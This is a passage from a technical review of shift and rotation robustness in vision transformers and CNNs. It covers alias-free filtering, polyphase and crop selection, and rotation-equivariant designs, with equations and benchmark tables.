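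Nobody seems to have measured label consistency under crop-shifts for a plain ViT with anchoring. Ding and colleagues tested random crops but reported only accuracy, which was 75.09% for ViT-S and 76.08% for the anchored version. Most of that one-point difference also appeared on uncropped images.

### Speed and existing models

The adaptive modules add no parameters but slow the models down. On one GPU, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' versions processed 8% (CvT) to 20% (MViTv2) fewer images per second than the originals. Choosing the patch grid was the slowest step because it works at full resolution. For Swin, it increased tokenization time from 8 to 36 milliseconds per batch.

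The modules can be added to a trained network, but the network then needs more training. In a CvT-13 already trained on CIFAR-10, swapping in the modules raised consistency under circular shifts from 76.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 57.4%. Ten more passes through the training data raised accuracy to 91.7%, and twenty raised it to 92.4%. A network trained with the modules from the start reached 93.9%.

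Ercan's averaging over four grid positions needs no retraining, but it takes 4.2 times as long as a single pass and does not guarantee that the model ignores whole-pixel shifts. He also trained a small network to weight the features from the four positions separately at each place in the image. With DINOv3, this raised the overlap score on ADE20K from 49.58% with equal weights to 50.31%. But compared with equal weights, it also raised the depth error from 0.628 to 0.739 and lowered matching accuracy from 39.98% to 38.30%, below the 39.02% of a single pass with the ordinary grid.

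## Methods aimed at sub-pixel and camera shifts

Polyphase selection guarantees a stable label only under whole-pixel circular shifts, which a moving camera rarely produces. Alias-free networks also handle fractional shifts by removing aliasing, the false detail that makes these shifts harmful. Crop selection runs before an existing classifier and deals with the new pixels that enter the frame.

### Filtering every layer of a CNN

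The alias-free approach began with a CNN. *Alias-Free Convnets* replaced every operation in ConvNeXt-T that can cause aliasing. Before each downsampling step, the modified network takes the Fourier transform of the feature map, removes the frequencies too high for the coarser grid, and transforms the result back. Zhang's blur only weakens those frequencies.

Non-linear layers need a different remedy because they create new frequencies. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that ConvNeXt uses, creates arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can fully represent. A polynomial creates only a limited range, so the network uses the activation function $a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2$, with three learned coefficients per channel. If the original grid can represent frequencies up to $B$, squaring produces frequencies up to $2B$. The network therefore first interpolates the map onto a grid 1.5 times as fine,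 which can represent frequencies up to $1.5B$. After the activation, frequencies between $1.5B$ and $2B$ reappear falsely between $B$ and $1.5B$, leaving those below $B$ correct. A filter then removes everything above $B$, and the network returns to the original grid.

Filtering at the input reduced accuracy to 78.99%. ConvNeXt's first layer is a convolution with a stride of four, with no non-linear layer before the reduction. Convolution and filtering are both linear, so their order doesn't matter, and filtering the output amounts to blurring the picture. An extra non-linear layer before the reduction brought accuracy back to 81.51%, because such a layer can turn fine detail into coarse information. For example, squaring a fine wave gives an even finer wave plus a constant, and the constant passes through the filter, preserving evidence of the texture.

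The table compares the finished network with the ordinary ConvNeXt-T and a polyphase version. Values are percentages. All three networks use circular padding, and all shifts are circular. The worst-case columns cover whole-pixel shifts of 1 to 31 pixels along each axis, the same range in half-pixel steps, and fractional shifts of up to one pixel.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, whole | Worst case, half | Worst case, up to 1 px |
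|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.12 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 76.63 | 73.65 | 77.82 |
| Polyphase | 82.11 | 100 | 93.2 | 82.11 | 79.68 | 76.31 |
| Alias-free | 81.04 | 100 | 100 | 81.04 | 81.04 | 81.04 |

Under shifts of up to one pixel, the polyphase network did worse than the unmodified one. The alias-free network lost no accuracy under any shift, but its accuracy was about a point lower to begin with. Its designers attribute most of that gap to the new normalisation, which divides a whole layer by one number instead of dividing each position by its own.

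They also tested the networks on ImageNet images damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. As the damage became more severe, the other two networks lost more accuracy to fractional shifts, up to 23% of their correct labels. Learned stability weakens on unfamiliar images, as Gruver and colleagues also found, whereas the alias-free network's stability doesn't depend on the image.

### Removing aliasing from a transformer

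A plain ViT is harder to repair because it does all its downsampling at once. A filter suited to a stride of 16 keeps only the frequencies that a 14 by 14 grid can represent, so the network would in effect see a 14 by 14 pixel image. Michaeli and Soudry's Alias-Free ViT avoids this by starting from XCiT, whose patch embedding is a short stack of strided convolutions. It runs each convolution with a stride of one, applies a filtered non-linearity, removes frequencies too high for the next grid, and then downsamples. Each filter discards only part of the detail, and the non-linear layers in between can preserve some of it in coarser form.

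All the non-linear layers follow the same steps of interpolating, applying the function, filtering and returning to the original grid. Unlike the CNN, the transformer keeps GELU. Replacing it with polynomials lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%, and most of the loss came from the patch embedding. Keeping GELU leaves some aliasing, so the network is only approximately invariant.

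Layer normalisation needed a change too. The usual version subtracts each token's mean and divides by that token's standard deviation. The division multiplies neighbouring tokens by different numbers, which distorts the waves that run across them. Michaeli and Soudry still subtract each token's own mean, a linear operation, but divide by one standard deviation computed over the whole layer:

$$\hat X_{ij} = \frac{X_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

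where $i$ numbers the tokens, $j$ numbers the channels and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A shift doesn't change $\sigma$, so every token keeps the same scale. They also drop the position encoding, which XCiT did not need: the smaller model scored 70.7% without it and 70.4% with it.

### Why the attention ignores shifts

Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys first, which gives a table of $N$ by $N$ entries, one for every pair of tokens. Michaeli and Soudry study attention that multiplies keys by values first:

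$$\mathrm{output} = Q\,f(K^\top V).$$

The table $K^\top V$ has one entry for every pair of channels, and each entry is a sum over all tokens. The function $f$ can be anything. Let $K_a$ be channel $a$ of the keys and $V_b$ channel $b$ of the values, each read as a signal along the row of tokens. Parseval's theorem expresses their product through the waves $\hat K_a$ and $\hat V_b$ that make up the two signals:

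$$K_a^\top V_b = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\hat K_a(\omega)\,\hat V_b(\omega)^{*}\,d\omega .$$

A shift by $\tau$ multiplies both $\hat K_a(\omega)$ and $\hat V_b(\omega)$ by the phase factor $e^{i\omega\tau}$. The star stands for complex conjugation, which turns the second factor into $e^{-i\omega\tau}$, so the two factors cancel for every $\omega$. The table, and therefore $f$ of the table, stays the same for any $\tau$, whole or fractional. The queries shift with the picture, and each output channel is a weighted sum of query channels with unchanged weights, so the output shifts too.

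In a row of four tokens with a single channel, a half-token shift can leave $K^\top V$ unchanged but change the output of softmax attention. Suppose every query is 1, and the keys and values are both 2, 0, −2, 0, which are samples of one full wave. Then $K^\top V$ is 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8. The shift turns the keys and values into 1.41, −1.41, −1.41, 1.41, and $K^\top V$ is still 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Softmax attention gives every token the output 1.52 before the shift and 1.26 after it.

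The softmax fails here because it acts on a table whose rows and columns represent positions. A shift by a whole token harmlessly reorders them. A shift by part of a token, such as one pixel with 16-pixel patches, blends neighbouring rows and columns, and applying the softmax after blending gives a different result from applying it before. XCiT also uses a softmax, but on a table of channel pairs that a shift leaves unchanged, so its attention did not need to be changed.

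The class token would interrupt the signal if it were among the patch tokens from the start, so it is added only for the last two blocks. There it adds a fixed term to the channel table and doesn't affect the argument.

### Results and cost

Michaeli and Soudry trained the original XCiT, a polyphase version and the alias-free version on ImageNet for 400 epochs each. The table gives results under circular shifts, in per cent. Each worst-case column covers 169 shifts, either up to six pixels along each axis in whole-pixel steps or up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

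| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, whole | Worst case, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Nano, polyphase | 68.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Small, polyphase | 81.3 | 100 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
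| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The alias-free transformer kept nearly all its accuracy under the worst whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts, and making it alias-free barely reduced accuracy on unshifted images. The polyphase version of Small matched it under whole-pixel shifts but was three points less accurate under half-pixel shifts.

The unmodified networks also allow a rough comparison of the two families. XCiT-Small lost 11 points of accuracy under the worst of 169 whole-pixel shifts, while ConvNeXt-T, which has similar size and accuracy, lost 5.5 points under the worst of 961. ConvNeXt has a total stride of 32 and pads circularly, so a shift of −6 pixels affects it exactly as a shift of 26 does. Its test therefore covered most of XCiT's shifts and many more. The result favours the CNN, but XCiT's position encoding and ordinary padding put it at a disadvantage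 under circular shifts.

Built-in invariance did not help the transformer learn from small data sets. When Michaeli and Soudry trained the larger model from scratch on CIFAR-100, the alias-free version reached 83.4% accuracy and the original 85.3%. On photographs of cars, the scores were 88.5% and 89.6%. When both were first trained on ImageNet, the alias-free version scored slightly higher, with 85.8% against 85.6% on CIFAR-100 and 93.0% against 92.6% on cars.

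The filters slow both training and inference. Training XCiT-Small took 69 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 98 for the polyphase version and 487 for the alias-free version. The alias-free ConvNeXt-T took 418 hours to train instead of 84, and 9.16 milliseconds per image at test time instead of 1.39. Much of this overhead may come from unoptimised code. Custom GPU routines cut training time about tenfold for an earlier image generator with similar filtered activations.

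### Alias-free networks under crop-shifts

The guarantee covers circular shifts only, but filtering also helps when new pixels enter the frame. Michaeli and Soudry found that the alias-free XCiT-Small had higher worst-case accuracy than the original XCiT-Small, its polyphase version, ViT-Base, Swin-T and CvT-13 under both crop-shifts and bilinear fractional shifts. Under the worst crop-shift of up to ten pixels along each axis, the alias-free ConvNeXt was 2.9 points more accurate than the original and 2 points more accurate than the polyphase version. It led only when the maximum shift was at least two pixels, presumably because its lower accuracy on unshifted images outweighed its stability under one-pixel shifts.

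Shifman and Weiss independently tested the alias-free CNN. Under random one-pixel crop-shifts, its predicted label stayed the same 99.05% of the time, compared with 96.10% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, so filtering removed about three quarters of the label changes. At nine pixels it removed about half. Polyphase selection removed an eighth or less of the label changes in the hybrids of Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, although their shifts and networks differed. One likely reason for the gap is that polyphase selection picks a single sampling grid, and a few border pixels can change which one it picks, whereas an alias-free network makes no such choice.

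In the independent test, the alias-free network also trailed ConvNeXt-T by more than its designers had reported. It scored 74.9% on the 1,000 test pictures and ConvNeXt-T scored 78.3%, a gap of 3.4 points instead of 1.1. An adversary allowed one pixel of movement could still change 2.7% of the alias-free network's predicted labels.

### Crop selection

Shifman and Weiss leave the classifier unchanged and select which crop of the image to give it. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every square crop of a fixed size, keeps those that score higher than their eight neighbours, and passes the highest-scoring of these to the classifier. When the camera moves by a pixel, most crops are still in the frame with the same pixels and therefore the same scores. If the selected crop is among them, the classifier receives the same input as before. For a ViT, this also means that the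 patch grid falls on the same points of the scene.

The score can be computed without finding the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products and applies a modulo function, which keeps only the remainder after division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions brighter or darker than their surroundings.

Shifman and Weiss prove a bound for scores that are effectively random, meaning that the best crop is equally likely to lie anywhere. Let the picture be $n$ pixels wide, the crop $k$ pixels, and the largest shift $\Delta$. One view contains $m = n-k+1$ crop positions along each axis. All shifted views together contain $m+2\Delta$, and $m-2\Delta$ are common to every view. If the best crop of all lies in this common region, it wins in every view, and the adversary fails. Hence

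$$P(\text{same crop in every view}) \ge \left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

For 224-pixel pictures and 140-pixel crops, the formula gives $(83/87)^2$ at a one-pixel shift, so at least 91.0% of pictures are safe. At nine pixels the guarantee falls to 42.3%. Smaller crops raise the guarantee but show the classifier less of the picture, and a 140-pixel crop already contains only 39% of it. Cropping 224 pixels from a 256-pixel picture would preserve normal accuracy but guarantee only 78% at one pixel.

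The table gives the measured worst-case consistency for 140-pixel crops, in per cent. "Neighbour" again means the stricter test on internal vectors.

| Model | Accuracy | Neighbour, 1 px | Neighbour, 9 px | Label, 1 px | Label, 9 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 62.42 | 26.91 | 93.45 | 84.16 |
| DINOv2, random score | 82.66 | 94.73 | 61.47 | 98.68 | 89.88 |
| DINOv2, Mexican hat | 82.43 | 95.14 | 63.08 | 98.78 | 89.45 |
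| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29 | 59.16 | 21.20 | 89.79 | 75.18 |
| ConvNeXt-T, Mexican hat | 72.87 | 94.30 | 58.12 | 97.94 | 82.95 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 | 65.58 | 29.13 | 94.35 | 85.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L, Mexican hat | 78.93 | 94.98 | 61.04 | 98.50 | 87.36 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt-T | 74.91 | 89.77 | 55.01 | 97.28 | 87.67 |

For DINOv2, worst-case retrieval consistency at one pixel rose from 62% to about 95%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. The ConvNeXts became equally stable but lost 4.5 to 5.4 points. DINOv2 handles partial views better, possibly because it was trained on matching crops.

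The benefit shrinks as the shifts grow. At nine pixels, ConvNeXt-L's label score rose by less than two points, and its labels were about as stable under random shifts with the Mexican hat (96.5%) as without it (96.3%). When the selected crop changes, the new one can come from anywhere in the picture and may show something quite different.

Crop selection also has a circular version, in which crops may wrap around the image edges. A whole-pixel circular shift then leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the method always selects the same one. With this version, DINOv2 had perfect consistency and 83.9% accuracy on all 50,000 validation images, compared with 84.1% without crop selection. Unlike polyphase selection, the method required no retraining.

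### Stable labels and correct labels

A classifier guaranteed to be stable under shifts can still give the wrong label. Azulay and Weiss point out that a classifier would be fully invariant to translation if it used only an image's power spectrum, which records the strength of each wave but not its position. *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (2026) describes a transformer whose tokens are these strengths. A shift cannot change them, but they omit the relative positions of the waves, which hold much of the information about an object's shape.

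Crop selection can likewise settle on a crop that misses the object and give the same wrong label every time. Worst-case accuracy would show whether the added stability makes up for these errors, but Shifman and Weiss report only consistency and ordinary accuracy. Their figures still set limits. A picture that the network labels correctly and consistently counts towards worst-case accuracy, so

$$A - (1-C_{\min}) \;\le\; A_{\min} \;\le\; A,$$

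where $A$ is ordinary accuracy. At one pixel, the unmodified ConvNeXt-L must score at least 83.47 − 5.65 = 77.8%, and the version with the Mexican hat can score at most 78.9%. Crop selection therefore raised its worst-case accuracy by about one point at best and may have lowered it. DINOv2 scores between 77.6% and 84.1% without the method and between 81.2% and 82.4% with it, which leaves the question open. Crop selection is clearly useful where an application needs the same vector each time. For correct labels, the case is much weaker.

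A score that favours informative crops might avoid the trade-off. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) uses a pretrained ResNet-18 to help choose the crop. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.9% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100, and the chosen crops tended to centre on the main object. The experiment did not measure stability under shifts.

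Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, apply the same idea to other changes, such as viewpoint and lighting. They generate many versions of a picture and classify the one that two large pretrained models rate as most typical. They warn that an invariant method can still choose a version unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, generalise the score used to rank the versions to any measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

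### Assumptions about the pixels outside the frame

Some real movements amount to circular shifts, so the guarantee of an alias-free network applies to them. *Alias-Free Convnets* gives the examples of an object moving over a uniform background, as in some face recognition and medical images, and a 360-degree camera turning sideways. No network can offer a general guarantee for ordinary camera movement, because the object may leave the frame.

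The alias-free guarantee also assumes that the pixels sample a scene with no detail too fine for the grid. Camera lenses blur the scene enough to nearly satisfy this assumption, but software that resizes pictures with a cruder rule may not preserve it. In a test that violated the assumption, using bilinear interpolation and a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, the alias-free CNN still beat the other networks by more than four points at the largest set of shifts.

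Crop selection assumes nothing about the new pixels except that a crop containing them is no more likely to be selected than any other. A bright lamp entering at the edge could break this assumption and change which crop the Mexican hat filter selects. The method also needs a picture larger than the crop, and Shifman and Weiss tested it only on pictures whose object stays in view.

Shifman and Weiss designed their crop-selection method for whole-pixel shifts and suggest enlarging the picture first to handle fractional ones. A fractional shift slightly alters every pixel value, and the modulo function can turn a slight change into a large change in the score, so the random version would probably often pick a different crop. The Mexican hat version is smoother and should tolerate such changes better. Crop selection works with any classifier, so one could also place it in front of an alias-free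 network, but their results do not include that combination.

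## Small rotations

Polyphase selection, alias-free filtering and crop selection all protect against shifts. A hand-held camera also rotates around its line of sight, which rotates the image, and a network that handles shifts may still fail on rotated images.

### How a turn moves the picture over the grid

A shift moves every point by the same distance. A turn by an angle $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by

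$$2r\sin\frac{\theta}{2}\approx r\theta,$$

with $\theta$ in radians. The table gives this distance in pixels for a picture 224 pixels wide, whose edges are 112 pixels from the centre and whose corners are 158.

| Angle | 28 px from the centre | 56 px | 112 px | 158 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1° | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 5° | 2.4 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 8.2° | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 22.7 |

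A rotation of 8.2 degrees moves the top edge of the scene sideways by a whole 16-pixel patch, so it lines up with the grid's columns again. Halfway to the centre, the scene moves by half a patch, the greatest possible misalignment, and the centre does not move. Polyphase selection cannot undo a rotation because it chooses one starting point for the whole picture, and no single shift of the grid can realign all three places.

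The scene also turns inside each patch, but only slightly at small angles. A patch's corner is about 11 pixels from its centre, so a one-degree turn moves the corner 0.2 pixels relative to the centre. Near the picture's edge, a one-degree turn therefore acts almost like a two-pixel shift, in a direction that depends on the patch's position.

At larger angles, the rotation of the image content within each patch matters more, and convolution has no built-in way to compensate for it. For example, a 2×2 filter with weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row gives 9 + 10 = 19 on a bright edge with values 9 and 5 above 0 and 0. After a clockwise quarter turn, the values are 0 and 9 above 0 and 5, and the filter gives 18 + 20 = 38. A quarter turn moves pixels exactly onto other pixels, so none of this change comes from interpolation. The patch embedding of a ViT computes the same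 kind of sum and has the same weakness.

Plain attention ignores token order, so a quarter turn that rearranged the tokens would make no difference to it. Position encodings remove this tolerance. *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) calls them the biggest hurdle to a ViT that is both simple and equivariant to rotations. Relative encodings help with shifts but do not solve this problem, because a turn changes the offsets between tokens. After a clockwise turn of 8.2 degrees, an object that was seven tokens to the right of another is also one token lower, so the model adds a different learned number to the attention score between them.

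### Consistency from 0 to 45 degrees

The two studies that compared complete networks and single operators under shifts also rotated ImageNet images by 0 to 45 degrees in steps of five and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same. In the appendix to *InternImage*, Wang and colleagues found that InternImage, ConvNeXt, Swin and PVTv2 were about equally consistent at small angles, but InternImage was clearly the most consistent above 10 degrees.

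*Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found much the same when it changed only the operator in a shared network. InternImage's deformable convolution was the most robust. ConvNeXt's convolution and the three kinds of attention performed similarly, with halo attention slightly ahead for rotations above 30 degrees. Both convolutions had beaten all the attention operators under shifts, but ConvNeXt's fixed filters did not keep that lead under rotation. This would be expected if their advantage came from equivariance to shifts.

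Deformable convolution may do better because its sampling points depend on the image, so the pattern of points can turn with an object. Early in training, halo attention was the most consistent operator, and the others, including deformable convolution, were about equal. Deformable convolution then quickly learned to be stable from the data. As in the shift tests, the best-performing operator was the researchers' own design, and the comparison did not include a plain ViT.

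The tests also provide little information about very small rotations. The first step, five degrees, moves the edge of a 224-pixel image by almost ten pixels, whereas the one-pixel shifts of Azulay and Weiss move it as far as a rotation of about half a degree would.

### Rotation error in 410 classifiers

Gruver and colleagues applied their local equivariance error, which measures how fast the output changes as a movement begins, to small rotations. Across the 410 classifiers, rotation error fell as accuracy rose, and CNNs, ViTs and mixers of equal accuracy did not differ noticeably. The same was true of shear, which slants the picture. Augmentation recipes often include rotation and shear, so many of the models probably learned some of this stability from altered training pictures.

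In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost identical for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main cause in every case. Geometry supports this conclusion, because a small rotation moves the few pixels under a filter almost as a shift would, except near the centre of the image. As with shifts, each layer's share is less certain than the total error. When an image rotates, a network could move the signal for a vertical edge to the channel for horizontal edges, and the measure would count this sensible response as an error.

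A second experiment tested whether a transformer can learn invariance to rotations of any size. Gruver and colleagues took a ViT pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images and trained it for another 100 passes on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits. E(2)-CNN, a CNN with rotation-equivariant filters, misclassified 0.68%, and five other networks designed for rotation misclassified between 1.09% and 2.28%. The ViT was more accurate than four of these six networks, although it was not designed for rotation.

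Pretraining was probably essential to that result. Zaheer and colleagues trained small ViTs from scratch on rotated digits for 200 epochs. Accuracy was 81.25% without augmentation and 91.67% with random shifts and rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, so even with augmentation the error was more than seven times that of the pretrained model. The pretrained model was also far larger. The digits are simple shapes on an empty background, so neither result can be used to predict a network's accuracy on slightly tilted photographs.

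### Position encodings on upright training pictures

Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026), in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, trained a small ViT (four layers, 16-pixel patches) only on upright images and tested it on rotated ones. One version used the usual learned position embeddings, and the other derived position information from the similarities between pairs of tokens instead of from their coordinates. The table gives percentage accuracy on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on a synthetic dataset in which the model identifies the direction of an arrow.

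| Data set | Encoding | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Learned | 76.7 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| FashionMNIST | Similarity | 84.7 | 77.6 | 64.6 |
| Arrows | Learned | 98.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 |
| Arrows | Similarity | 99.5 | 97.0 | 89.5 |

The results on the arrows are the clearest evidence that the encoding matters. The two versions were almost equally accurate at five degrees, but between five and ten degrees the learned embeddings lost 23 points and the similarity encoding lost 2.5. The FashionMNIST gap is harder to interpret. It was already eight points at five degrees and did not widen, and the tables omit accuracy on unrotated images, so the similarity version may have been more accurate even without rotation. At 30 degrees the learned embeddings did better, with 32.8% against 23.8% for the similarity encoding.

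Santomauro and colleagues also prove that the similarity encoding changes by at most a constant times the rotation angle. Their proof rotates the token vectors themselves, whereas rotating an image changes which pixels each patch contains, so the theorem does not directly explain the experiment. They did not test a CNN, and a ViT trained with ordinary augmentation might depend much less on its encoding.

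### Built-in rotation or rotated training pictures

A network can also have rotations built in. REViT applies each filter in several orientations, for instance at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and keeps a separate map for each. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates the maps and changes their order, but leaves their values unchanged. Attention then compares tokens across both positions and orientations. REViT has no position encoding because its convolutions already provide information about position.

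With eight orientations, REViT reached 98.92% accuracy on the rotated digits, compared with 98.5% for a CNN with the same eight orientations and about three quarters as many parameters. The two families performed almost equally well once both had rotations built in. On upright ImageNet pictures, REViT scored 79.27% with 18 million parameters, while a ViT with 22 million parameters, trained with rotations and flips, scored 72.08%. REViT's convolutions probably account for part of this gap.

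These designs guarantee less for small turns than their name suggests, because a turn of two degrees falls between the orientations of every version. With four orientations, the internal features of both REViT and the matching CNN followed a quarter turn almost exactly, with errors of about 0.00001 compared with 0.31 for an ordinary ViT. With eight orientations, the error rose to about 0.02 for both, which Zaheer and colleagues attribute to interpolation at odd multiples of 45 degrees. Accuracy did not keep improving as orientations were added. It was 99.01% with 12 and 98.89% with 16, and more orientations also require more computation.

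*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* also makes a ViT equivariant to rotations and reflections. *Equi-ViT* (2026) makes only the patch embedding rotation-equivariant. Its accuracy on microscope images of tissue stayed nearly constant when the test images were rotated. This suggests that the patch embedding causes much of a ViT's sensitivity to rotation, at least for images with no natural upright position.

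Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, compared built-in rotation equivariance with augmentation most directly, but for a third family of networks. Their baseline, VMamba, cuts a picture into patches as a vision transformer does, then scans the tokens in four directions instead of using attention. They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes with random rotations of different sizes and compared it with a version equivariant to quarter turns. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

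| Rotations in training | VMamba, upright | VMamba, worst quarter turn | Equivariant version, upright and all quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96 | 74.86 | 88.54 |
| Up to 30° | 87.80 | 75.72 | 88.58 |
| Up to 120° | 86.52 | 79.12 | 88.44 |
| Up to 180° | 86.50 | 85.00 | 88.48 |

Training on every angle removed most of VMamba's weakness to rotation but lowered its accuracy on upright pictures by about 1.5 points. Training on turns of up to 30 degrees, the range that matters for a tilted camera, changed upright accuracy by only 0.16 points. Zhao and colleagues also tested both networks at every multiple of 15 degrees, and the equivariant version was more accurate at each one. However, its predicted label is guaranteed to stay the same only under quarter turns.

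For CNNs, the benefit of equivariance depended on the amount of training data. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained a ConvNeXt and a version equivariant to quarter turns on nine data sets of 3,300 to 262,000 images. Trained from scratch, the equivariant network was 10.3 points more accurate on average, with a sixth of the parameters. Its lead shrank by about ten points for every tenfold increase in data, and the trend line reaches zero at roughly 267,000 images. When both networks started from ImageNet pre-training, the equivariant one was 2.8 points less accurate. Hölzl and colleagues report a similar pattern for transformers.

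Augmentation mostly hurt the ordinary ConvNeXt. Random quarter turns lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points on average. Turns of up to 30 degrees lowered it on seven of the nine data sets, and the average drop across all nine was about two points. All of these networks trained from scratch on fairly small data sets, where the extra variety is hardest to learn from.

The best equivariant network may change its label even under a quarter turn, because its final layer can tell the four orientations apart. A version whose final layer ignores orientation always keeps the same label under quarter turns, but it was five points less accurate on average. On pictures of scenes, where the sky is usually at the top, it was much less accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt. All these scores were measured on pictures in their original orientation, so they show how efficiently the networks learn, not how they respond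 to a small tilt.

### Rotation as an attack

Average accuracy at fixed angles can miss an image that a model misclassifies only at, say, seven degrees. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst rotation without also shifting the image, but they tested only CNNs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested both CNNs and vision transformers, but always searched for the worst combination of shift and rotation.

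Separating the two would take little computation. A search over rotations alone, from −30 to 30 degrees in half-degree steps, needs 121 versions of each picture, about a twentieth of the number in the combined attack. Each half-degree step moves the edge of a 224-pixel picture by about one pixel. The two-degree steps of the combined attack move it by about four, so the combined attack could miss narrow ranges of angles that change a label.

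### Turning the object instead of the picture

Some studies use "rotation" to mean a change in an object's pose, which is a different problem from in-plane rotation. Rotating the camera around its line of sight rearranges what is already in the picture, apart from the borders. Turning a microwave around its vertical axis hides the door and reveals the back, so rearranging the original pixels cannot produce the new view. Equivariance to in-plane rotation therefore gives no guarantee for changes in pose.

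Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, compared ConvNeXt with Swin at five matched settings of size and training data. They rendered 92 objects in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting, then turned each object around its vertical axis in steps of 15 degrees. In other tests they moved the camera around the object or from a frontal view to one directly above. They scored each network by the share of its correct answers in a reference view that stayed correct in the new view, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

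On average, ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin, both when the object turned and when the camera circled it. The gap was smaller when the object turned and the lighting stayed fixed, so part of ConvNeXt's lead with the moving camera may come from handling changes in lighting better. Both families lost many correct answers in unusual views. The largest ConvNeXt, pre-trained on a bigger version of ImageNet, had the best results for views from directly above, but it still lost about 27% of the answers it had got right from 45 degrees.
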